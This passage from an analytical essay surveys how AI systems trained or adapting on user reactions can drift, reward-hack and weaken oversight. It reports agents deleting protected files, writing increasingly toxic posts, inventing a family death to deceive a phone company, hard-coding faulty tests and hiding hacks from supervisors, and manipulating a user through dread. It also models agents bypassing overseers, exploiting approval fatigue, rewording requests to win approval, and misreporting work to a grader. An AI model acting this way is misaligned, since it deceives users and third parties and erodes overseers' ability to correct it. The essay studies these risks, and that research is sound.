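Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with the separate reward model. After a user replies, the same language model reconsiders its earlier answer with that reply in view. Each token of the answer then has two probabilities, $p_{\text{before}}$ without the user's reply and $p_{\text{after}}$ with it. The training signal for the token is

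$$A = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Both probabilities take account of the earlier conversation and the answer up to that token. Suppose the model starts a draft email with "Hey", which had a probability of 0.4, and the user then asks for a more formal tone. If "Hey" would have had a probability of only 0.1 with that request in the model's context, the signal is $\log(0.1/0.4)$, or about −1.4, and training makes "Hey" less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training changes little.

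Training on 14,000 real conversations modestly improved an eight-billion-parameter model's scores on standard tests. In another experiment, with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a smaller model beat its untrained version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model adapted quickly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested how well the model follows a user's preferences, but not whether it changes them. In the simulations, the researchers decided what users wanted and when that would change, so the experiments couldn't have shown the model changing users' preferences. They warn that the method can't distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. The model could also mislead users. If a chatbot makes a false but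 reassuring claim and the user writes "Thanks, that's a relief", the method may well make the claim more likely, because nothing in the reply indicates that it is false.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on what people do with its suggestions instead of what they say about them. When Tencent Cloud's code-completion tool suggests code, the system waits until the programmer has finished with that part of the file. It then trains the model to produce the final code directly. Programmers accepted 35.7% of suggestions after this training, up from 25.7%.

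A programmer's approval counts here only if the code survives, so merely looking right is rewarded less. But the suggestion still influences the final code. If a busy programmer leaves a mediocre suggestion unchanged, it becomes the training target for the next version. Retraining can then settle on behaviour that the system helped to produce, as with the study app whose forecasts changed how long a student worked.

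### Whether the users changed

The companies' accounts report what people clicked, wrote or kept, but they don't measure whether training on those reactions lastingly changed users' standards or preferences.

The closest evidence is about ChatGPT use in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The research came before the April 2025 update, and it doesn't isolate the effect of training a model on users' reactions.

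The journalists also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. For some users the effects lasted weeks or months. Such cases are serious enough to justify precautions, but we can't tell from them how the same people would have fared with a chatbot trained differently. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These figures don't measure how users had changed over time.

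A company could measure lasting change in users' standards by assigning some users at random to a version trained without live reactions. After six months, it would show both groups the same replies, written by a third model, and compare their ratings. If users of the reaction-trained version rated flattery or unsupported claims higher than the other group did, that would suggest their standards had shifted. A week-long comparison of two reaction-trained versions can't show this.

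People's attachment to GPT-4o has affected OpenAI's decisions. When GPT-5 replaced it, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality. Fortune (2026) reported that users had saved GPT-4o from retirement once and were protesting again because OpenAI planned to withdraw it on 13 February 2026. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Attachment can therefore help a model stay in service even if it was never part of the reward. The attachment could have been a by-product of the warmth that earned GPT-4o good ratings, so the protests don't show that training selected for attachment.

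## Adaptation during use through conversation history, memory and agents

Even the fastest retraining described so far takes a few hours to change a model's behaviour. Within a conversation, a model with frozen weights can adapt in seconds, because its internal state holds a growing record of its outputs and what followed them:

$$z^{AI}_t = (\text{instructions},\ a_0,\ o_1,\ a_1,\ o_2,\ \ldots,\ o_t)$$

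*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that researchers often call this kind of adaptation during use in-context reinforcement learning. The model can use the results in its context to do more of what worked, even though nobody computes a gradient.

### A post rewritten for engagement

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied an agent that runs a Twitter account and is told to increase engagement. Suppose it posts "Delays on Line 4 this morning, allow an extra 20 minutes" and gets three likes. The post and the number of likes go into its context, and it next tries "Another morning ruined by Line 4", which gets forty. With both results in its context, it then writes a post calling the people who run Line 4 a disgrace.

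In the experiment, both engagement and the toxicity of the tweets rose over repeated rounds. Pan and colleagues named this problem *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model gets better at a goal during use and causes harm that the goal leaves out. No training step had rewarded hostility towards railway managers, but a model trained on large amounts of online text has presumably learned that angry posts attract attention, and the engagement figures give it a reason to use that knowledge.

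Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, define the problem by comparing an agent's record after $t$ steps, $\tau_t$, with its record after the first step. If people would judge the later record more helpful for the user's instruction $u$ but less safe, the agent has hacked its reward:

$$R_h(u, \tau_t) > R_h(u, \tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(u, \tau_t) < R_s(u, \tau_1)$$

The definition doesn't require the model to intend anything, or even to represent engagement as a reward.

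The Twitter agent exploits its readers' existing taste for arguments. The experiment used another language model to simulate the audience, so it couldn't show whether months of angry posts would make real readers angrier and future angry posts more successful.

### Changing the plan

Pan and colleagues call the rewriting of tweets *output refinement*. They also describe *policy refinement*, in which the agent changes its plan after meeting an obstacle. One of their agents, running on GPT-3.5, tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. An error message can be enough to trigger policy refinement, because it shows that the permitted route has failed while the instructions still require the agent to finish.

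The obstacle can also be a person. Suppose someone asks an agent to get their phone bill reduced. The agent asks the phone company's employee politely, and when that fails, it truthfully mentions a competitor's offer. When that fails too, it makes up a death in the family. The agent changed its strategy in response to the employee's reactions, and it deceived someone who isn't its user.

A standard safety test that grades only one tweet or one letter to the phone company could miss both problems, because the model never receives the disappointing reply that leads it to write a worse tweet or letter. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing models over more rounds of feedback, with more kinds of feedback and with unusual events such as errors.

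### What happens with other models

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with four models, again using a language model, GPT-3.5, to score engagement. They also tested the models on tasks with simulated tools and used GPT-4 to detect unsafe behaviour. Their safeguard, LCO, has the model list task-specific safety rules before it starts. LCO then generates, combines and rewrites candidate actions, and picks one that is safe and effective.

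| Model | Runs in which toxicity rose | With LCO | Unsafe behaviour in tool tasks | With LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 46% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 37% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 43% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 53% | 33% | 6% |

Toxicity would rise in about half of the runs by chance even if it had no trend, so the result for GPT-3.5 is weak, although its average upward trend was statistically detectable. The effect is clear for the other three models. LCO's success with tweets is partly to be expected, since it uses a toxicity score to choose among candidates. A much simpler method, prompting the model to put safety before the task, did better than LCO on toxicity with GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 but worse with the other two models.

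All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on newer ones comes mostly from programming, where the feedback is a test result instead of a person's reaction. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect tests that they couldn't edit. If a faulty test says that sorting 3, 1, 2 should give 3, 1, 2, a model can pass by adding a special case for that list to its code, which makes the program worse. Even the latest models did a lot of this kind of thing, and training on deliberately faulty feedback only partly reduced it.

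Such tricks can also spread. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how they pass between coding agents that interact. Some agents submitted code containing a hack while their written reasoning left it out or presented it as a legitimate precaution, so a supervisor who read only the reasoning would miss the problem. The underlying model could recognise the same mechanisms as hacks, but it rationalised them when it evaluated its own work.

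However, agents don't always respond to feedback. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social site whose members are AI agents. If agents learned from upvotes and comments, their next posts should resemble their earlier successes more than their earlier failures. On average, the new posts resembled both equally, and shuffled data gave similar results. The agents kept writing what their model or initial prompt inclined them to write.

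The task is a likely explanation for the difference. The Twitter agent had instructions to increase engagement and received its past results each time it wrote. An agent on Moltbook may have had no such goal, or may never have checked how its last post did.

### Lessons stored in memory

Stored memory can carry such lessons into later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that keep records of past tasks and consult them before new ones. In a simulated customer service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with high ratings. The paper also illustrates such an agent offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them.

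The agent's memory contained customers' ratings but not what refunds cost the shop. Suppose refunds average 4.8 stars and justified refusals 2.5. An agent that consults only those records has a reason to give refunds even when a refusal would be justified. In a medical version, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro used records in which reassurance had been well received, and it offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound.

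These are simulations, some with memories that the researchers wrote, so we can't tell from them how often it happens in products. But they show that a stored correlation can override knowledge the model clearly has (in Gemini 2.5 Pro's case, that gunshot wounds need an ambulance).

Lessons in memory needn't stay there. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models play two grid puzzles without being told the rules. After each batch of games, the model wrote down what it had learned. The researchers then trained a copy to behave without the notes as the original behaved with them. For a situation $x$, notes $e$ and reply $y$, training minimises

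$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \Big\|\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<k})\Big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ. Notes alone stopped helping once they filled the context, but moving them into the weights and starting again raised the success rate further. By the third round, one model's replies were also about 30% shorter.

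The paper describes the method as reward-free because its formula uses no reward model or human rating. But if the notes in a customer service system recorded that refunds please people, the method would still train that lesson into every copy of the model, and deleting the notes afterwards would no longer remove it.

### Assistants that keep working after the conversation ends

Muse, which Meta announced on 8 September 2026, is one of two products launched that month that combine memory with the ability to act. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that remembers what matters to someone, makes unprompted suggestions, and can act on a detail the person mentioned only once. It can plan a dinner party around a recipe saved on Instagram and the guests' dietary restrictions. It keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when something changes. Users can name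 it, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Journalists who obtained Muse's internal instructions found a more systematic memory. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that Muse maps its users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) reported WIRED's finding that the instructions call for hourly updates covering relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen connections.

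OpenAI launched its own agents, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers, learns how its user likes to work, and continues projects between conversations. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, describes an update from that summer that lets ChatGPT revise its memories as time passes.

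A chatbot that recommends going to bed early doesn't normally find out whether the user did, but an agent with access to a calendar, email and documents may see what its user did next.

Suppose Rosa asks her agent to get her thesis finished by March and lets it read her drafts folder. On Monday it sends a neutral reminder, and she works for an hour. On Tuesday it mentions how disappointed her supervisor will be, and she works for three. The agent saves a note about this and mentions the supervisor again on Wednesday. It can now increase the number of pages she writes, which is its measure of success, by using reminders to change her state of mind. Rosa chose the goal herself, but she did not ask for the dread that the reminders now cause her each day.

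The agent's note could easily be wrong. Suppose two styles of reminder each work half the time, and the agent tries each three times. The chance that one style comes out ahead is about 69%. A recommender that serves millions of people can average out these chance differences, but an agent learning from one person may store them as facts about that person and act on them for months.

The published accounts of Muse and dots don't show that either product behaves like Rosa's agent. In both, users set the goals, and OpenAI says they also define what a dot may do on its own. In its announcement, Meta doesn't name any measure that training or product tests are meant to maximise. Meta says Muse doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, which removes one way it could make money by influencing users, though it also plans to sell subscriptions. Both companies can use some conversations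 for further training. Meta lets Muse's users opt out, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the same choice for ChatGPT.

Even a well-behaved agent can change what its user is comfortable with. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes setting up a dot he named Puck, which started with little access and asked for more as his tasks required it. He writes that the pacing felt natural and let him get comfortable with expanding what Puck could do. Asking for access gradually is probably good design, since a request makes more sense when there is a reason for it. But his willingness to grant access grew through the interaction, and a company that chose between designs by how much access people grant would be selecting for designs that increase this willingness.

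Memory controls help with some of this. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things, and dots have a pause button. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that people need control over how an agent infers and updates its picture of them, as well as over individual records. Rosa might delete the record that she is afraid of her supervisor, but the agent might keep its conclusion that stern reminders suit her.

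### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that an assistant is better at persuading people when it has information about them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. When the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time ($1.81/2.81 \approx 0.64$). Without these facts, GPT-4's advantage over people was small enough to be due to chance.

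*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger set of experiments, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalising the conversation changed its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and changing the model's instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

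The results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' main figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the personal data. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with and without it, which is uncertain in a study of 900 people. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Their result is the better guide, and it suggests that a handful of personal facts adds little to a political argument.

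That average could still hide a large effect on a few people, like the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation. If personalisation made a message 20 points more effective with 2% of people and no more effective with anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points.

A persistent agent also has a different kind of knowledge from the models in the experiments, which were given facts about a stranger for a single conversation. An agent that has sent Rosa two hundred reminders has a record of what she did after each one, and it can choose when to contact her and which options to offer, as well as what to say. Neither study tested that, so Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't show that memory adds little to influence, and Salvi and colleagues' 81% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what Muse or a dot could do.

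### Drift without an incentive

A person and a system can change each other even if nothing rewards the system for it. Suppose an assistant records in its user's profile that he is a night owl and schedules his demanding tasks for the evening. He stays up to finish them, sleeps late, and starts answering messages at midnight. When the assistant next updates his profile, it treats this behavior as strong evidence that he is a night owl, even though its own scheduling helped produce the behavior.

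*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) measured this kind of process. Participants briefly viewed groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group was, on the whole, more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, although the two were equally common. A neural network trained on these answers classified groups as "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then did the task while seeing the network's answers. They began with no bias, but their share of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56% over repeated trials. Participants who interacted with other people's answers instead didn't show this effect.

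The network exaggerated the bias because this made it match its training labels more often. If the faces were too ambiguous for the picture to help, and 53% were labeled "sad", guessing "sad" 53% of the time would match only about 50% of the labels. Always guessing "sad" would match 53%. Training for accuracy can therefore turn a slight bias into a strong one, even when it doesn't reward the network for its effect on the next person who sees its answers.

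The experiment covered one turn of the loop, because the researchers didn't retrain the network on the people it had influenced. A simple model shows what further turns could do. Let $h_t$ be the person's bias. The system learns from the person and ends up with a bias of $g\,h_t$, and the person then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the system:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha\,(g\,h_t - h_t) = \big[1 + \alpha(g-1)\big]\,h_t$$

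If the system exaggerates the person's bias by half ($g = 1.5$) and the person moves a fifth of the way towards the system's view ($\alpha = 0.2$), the bias grows by 10% a round and nearly doubles in seven rounds. If the system mirrors the person's bias ($g = 1$), the bias stays the same. If the system has no bias ($g = 0$), the person's bias shrinks by a fifth each round and is down to about half after three. Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate system improved people's judgements, so a closed loop can correct people as well as mislead them. The model leaves out much, including the other influences in a person's life, which usually counteract the drift.

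*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes a single extreme case in which one of the authors was also the subject. He wrote elaborate instructions for a chatbot, including a detailed psychological portrait of himself, to help him regulate his thinking. Within 48 hours he was handing decisions to it and using its text to answer criticism. Two people noticed the change before he told them about it, and one later became the co-author. He has a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder and had lost sleep while building the system, and Cheng and Song accept that a hypomanic episode could explain some or all of what happened. The case shows that this happened to one person, but not what caused it or how common it is.

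### Why drift and incentives need different remedies

The equation for drift has no reward term, so rewarding the night owl's assistant differently, shortening its horizon or hiding its users' ratings from it would not change the loop. Drift depends on how much the system exaggerates what it learns ($g$) and how far the person follows it ($\alpha$). A developer can reduce $g$ by checking the system against something other than its user's past behaviour, such as the true expressions of the faces, or by occasionally scheduling a demanding task in the morning and observing the result. People can reduce $\alpha$ by writing down their own answer before they look at the system's.

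Measures such as wiping an agent's memory or warning its user work less well when the agent has an incentive to influence that user. If an agent is instructed to maximise the time a user spends with it, and its profile of the user is wiped every month, it needs only a few days to relearn what keeps the user there. Warning users to think for themselves changes which messages work, but the agent can adapt to that too. Drift without an incentive behind it doesn't adapt to corrections. If it resumes after a correction, it starts from wherever the correction left the person.

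Drift and an incentive to change people can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Drift tends to carry people further in the direction they already lean, while an incentive leads the system to move them towards whatever state yields the most reward. The two directions can coincide, as they did with Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender. A better test, as with recommenders, is to compare versions of the system trained with and without credit for later reward.

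A company can also end up selecting for drift. Hall and Hart (2026) compared a chatbot that agreed with people with one that challenged them. The 438 participants preferred the agreeable chatbot but learned more from the other. An outer loop that selects for users' preferences would therefore keep the agreeable chatbot, even if its agreement began as unintended echoing of users.

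## Overseers whose decisions the system can observe

Agents that can delete files or spend money often have to ask a person before they act. Suppose a coding agent proposes a command, and its user, Tom, can approve it, change it or stop the agent. His answer decides what happens next and also gives the agent information. A refusal enters the agent's context at once. If Tom clicks "always allow this", that permission carries over to later sessions, and if the developer trains the agent on his decisions, they also change its weights. Supervision is therefore another closed loop. Depending on what its reward measures, the agent can gain a reason to leave the decision to Tom, bypass him or influence him.

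### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

An agent with almost any goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent does better by letting a person decide whether to switch it off.

In their game, a robot is considering one action, worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to maximise the value to the human.

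Suppose Tom's agent is considering deleting a folder of old log files. It estimates a 70% chance that this would help him, for a gain of 10 points, and a 30% chance that he still needs the files, for a loss of 20. Deleting them immediately has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. If the agent asks first and Tom always decides correctly, he blocks the deletion exactly when it would hurt him, so the expected value is $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, which is 6 points higher.

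In general, if $\pi^H(U)$ is the chance that the human approves an action worth $U$, the gain from asking is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\ 0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The agent has reason to ask only if the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If Tom decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only half a point, and the agent would do better to act. The paper compares a shutdown decided this way to a lightning strike, which carries no information about the action.

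Real supervisors fall between these extremes. The table adds a Tom who decides wrongly 20% of the time, and a more confident agent.

| Agent's belief that deleting helps | Acts immediately | Asks a Tom who is always right | Asks a Tom who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

The confident agent does better by not asking Tom, who is fallible. Sometimes not asking is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an agent whose 95% confidence is mistaken will also decide not to ask.

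If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the human overruled the robot's best guess at random, where $C$ is the event that the human overrules it.

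An agent with no idea what its user wants isn't useful, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the game to other kinds of human error, describes the same balance.

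The result also depends on the off switch being the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs, and then deciding for itself. The robot in the game also cannot change what the human wants or how well the human judges. An agent trained to maximise Tom's approvals rather than his benefit would gain from any way of asking that makes him more likely to say yes.

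### When each side has private information

Tom may know what he needs, but the agent may have seen files that he hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the human has all the robot's information. It still assumes that both want the same outcome and that the human decides rationally.

In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only the user can see. The code is of a legacy or modern type, which only the assistant can see. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

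| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because approving is worth −1 on average. A user on version 2.0 should approve, for an average of 2. Overall, this plan is worth 1 point.

The assistant does best if it runs legacy code without asking and checks with the user only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 point on average and modern code 2.5, because the user approves modern code only on version 2.0, so the plan averages 1.75 points. An assistant that shares the user's goals can therefore do better by sometimes bypassing the user, even if the user is perfectly rational.

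The plan works partly because the user can infer the type of code from whether the assistant asks. This is possible if the assistant asks only about modern code, but not if it asks every time.

Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. A second version of the example has three equally likely system versions and two new types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
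| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time. The user approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1 point. If the user sees the whole number, the best plan is to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which the user refuses only on version 1.0. This averages 1.33 points, while asking every time would now average 1.17. Seeing the whole number therefore improves the result but halves the number of decisions the user makes.

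Letting the assistant and the user communicate can have the same effect. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, always deferring to the user is one of the best plans. But Garber and colleagues prove that when messages are limited, letting the assistant send more of them can make it defer less often under the best plan. The extra messages never lower the value of the best plan.

Garber and colleagues warn that an assistant that bypasses people to maximise the payoffs in such a model could do harm, because the payoffs may leave out some of what people want. Less asking may therefore be harmful even though these plans are defined as the ones that produce the most value for the user. They also say it is unclear how often their examples arise naturally. The game lasts one round and includes no penalty for taking up the user's attention, so it can't show what happens when an agent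 asks hundreds of times.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a longer relationship in which attention takes effort. At each step, the agent chooses whether to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
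| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, a person can stop the agent only if the agent asks and the person is paying attention. They deliberately left out forced overrides to find out when an agent would submit to oversight voluntarily.

They prove that, under two conditions, the person doesn't lose when an agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation. One condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single shared quantity, $\Phi$, rises or falls by exactly as much as either side gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. The person's total reward is then

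$$V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_{H}) + U^{H}(\pi_{AI})$$

where the last term depends only on the agent's policy. The other condition, which they call *ask-burden*, is that this last term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. Together they give the guarantee. If the agent gains by playing, $\Phi$ has risen, and nothing else in the person's total has fallen.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward:

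$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{person oversees}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 when the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. The penalty for asking discourages needless questions like those Composer asked to avoid penalties for risky edits. When the agent and the person share a reward, though, the guarantee is true almost by definition, because any gain for the agent is an equal gain for the person. The difficult part is writing a reward that includes everything the person cares about.

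#### Tests in a grid and with language models

Overman and Bayati first trained an agent to cross a simple grid, then put lava on its route. The simulated overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training with the shared reward, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and asking and overseeing each fell from about 50% of steps to 28%.

They then built 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses software tools on incomplete instructions. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't give an amount or say whether to buy or sell. They trained two versions of a Qwen3 language model with about 30 billion parameters. The first chose between playing and asking, and the second stood in for the human and chose between trusting and overseeing. Each learned separately from the shared reward.

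After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human's role oversaw 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones. Average reward on 30 scenarios kept out of training rose from about −20 to 8.4.

This shows that two models can learn when to consult each other, but it is weak evidence about people. The simulated overseer learned from a reward that counted violations, whereas a human supervisor may never find out about one. In risky situations, the simulation always prevented the violation if the agent asked and the overseer oversaw. The overseer also never got tired, and the agent couldn't make a bad action look safe by describing it differently.

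#### What happens without the conditions

Suppose a company rewards a travel agent with 1 point for each completed booking. Tom gains 10 points from a correct booking and loses 40 from a wrong one, and 30% of the agent's proposals are wrong. If the agent asks before booking, Tom approves only the correct proposals, so the agent averages 0.7 points per proposal and Tom averages 7. If the agent books without asking, its average rises to 1 and Tom's falls to −5. The agent can gain from autonomy while Tom loses because their rewards measure different things.

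The guarantee can also fail when ask-burden is the only condition missing. For example, a new manager may learn the job by answering an agent's questions. When the agent stops asking, the manager loses that way of learning, and the shared quantity doesn't count the loss.

Overman and Bayati prove weaker guarantees for cases that nearly meet the conditions. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can cost the person at most

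$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 40 points, not far below the 50-point penalty for touching lava in the grid experiment. In the worst case, then, small differences in what the two sides want can matter a great deal over a long interaction.

### How people's approval habits change

An AI's questions take up a person's time and may make their answers worse. The conference summary of *The Oversight Game* notes that someone whose AI asks too often will stop giving useful responses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

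The best available figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. A summary of the same research on the online wiki jc-aiwiki adds that the interruption rate also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be moving from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when something looks wrong.

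Anthropic described the change as a steady growth in trust. But it cautions in its report, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the agent from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of declining attention. Users approved 97% of requests to run individual actions. That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they apparently pay more attention when the agent asks about something substantial.

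To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start. Still, most people approved the commands even though they were obviously dangerous.

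The off-switch game shows how much this could weaken the case for asking. In the example of Tom's log files, if he approves 97% of helpful deletions and catches 17% of harmful ones, asking is worth 1.81 points, compared with 1 point for acting immediately. If he instead catches only 5% of harmful ones, asking is worth 1.09 points, and even a small penalty for interrupting him would make it better not to ask.

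Tom can lose the habit of reading requests just because hundreds of them were harmless, even if the agent has no incentive to change him. This is the same kind of drift described for the night owl's assistant. The agent gains an influence incentive if training rewards it for finished tasks over a long enough period, because a less careful Tom blocks fewer tasks.

### When the agent writes the evidence

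Tom usually judges an action by what the agent writes about it. He reads a request beforehand, perhaps an explanation during the work, and a report at the end. These texts inform him, but they also affect the agent's evaluation. *Feedback tampering* means gaining reward by corrupting the evidence or judgement behind an evaluation instead of by doing better work.

Suppose an agent needs Tom's approval to delete 4,200 customer records that nobody has opened for a year. It could describe the same action as "Permanently delete 4,200 customer records?" or "Clean up unused data?" If Tom approves the first wording 60% of the time and the second 95% of the time, training on his approvals will favour the second. If the developer's log records only his clicks, it won't show which wording he saw.

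The vague wording exploits Tom's inattention. If it also leads him to see clean-up requests as routine and approve the next one without reading it, it shapes him as well. The agent can do both without lying. A method called decoupled approval is meant to break the link between an action's influence on the overseer and the approval that action receives. It does this by collecting judgements on actions other than the one the agent carries out.

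An assistant that shares a person's goals can still have a reason to withhold information from them. Garber and colleagues consider a user who doesn't draw any conclusion from being asked. In some games, giving this user more information leads to a worse result for both the user and the assistant. An assistant that could choose what the user sees might therefore do better by showing less. Garber and colleagues cite earlier research by Emmons and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about assistants tampering with what people observe.

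In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) examined test runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model described its work so convincingly that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. The code showed that the grader was right, because the numbers the model reported using differed slightly from those in its solution. We can't tell whether training had rewarded misleading reports, but this one nearly led peralice to dismiss a correct warning.

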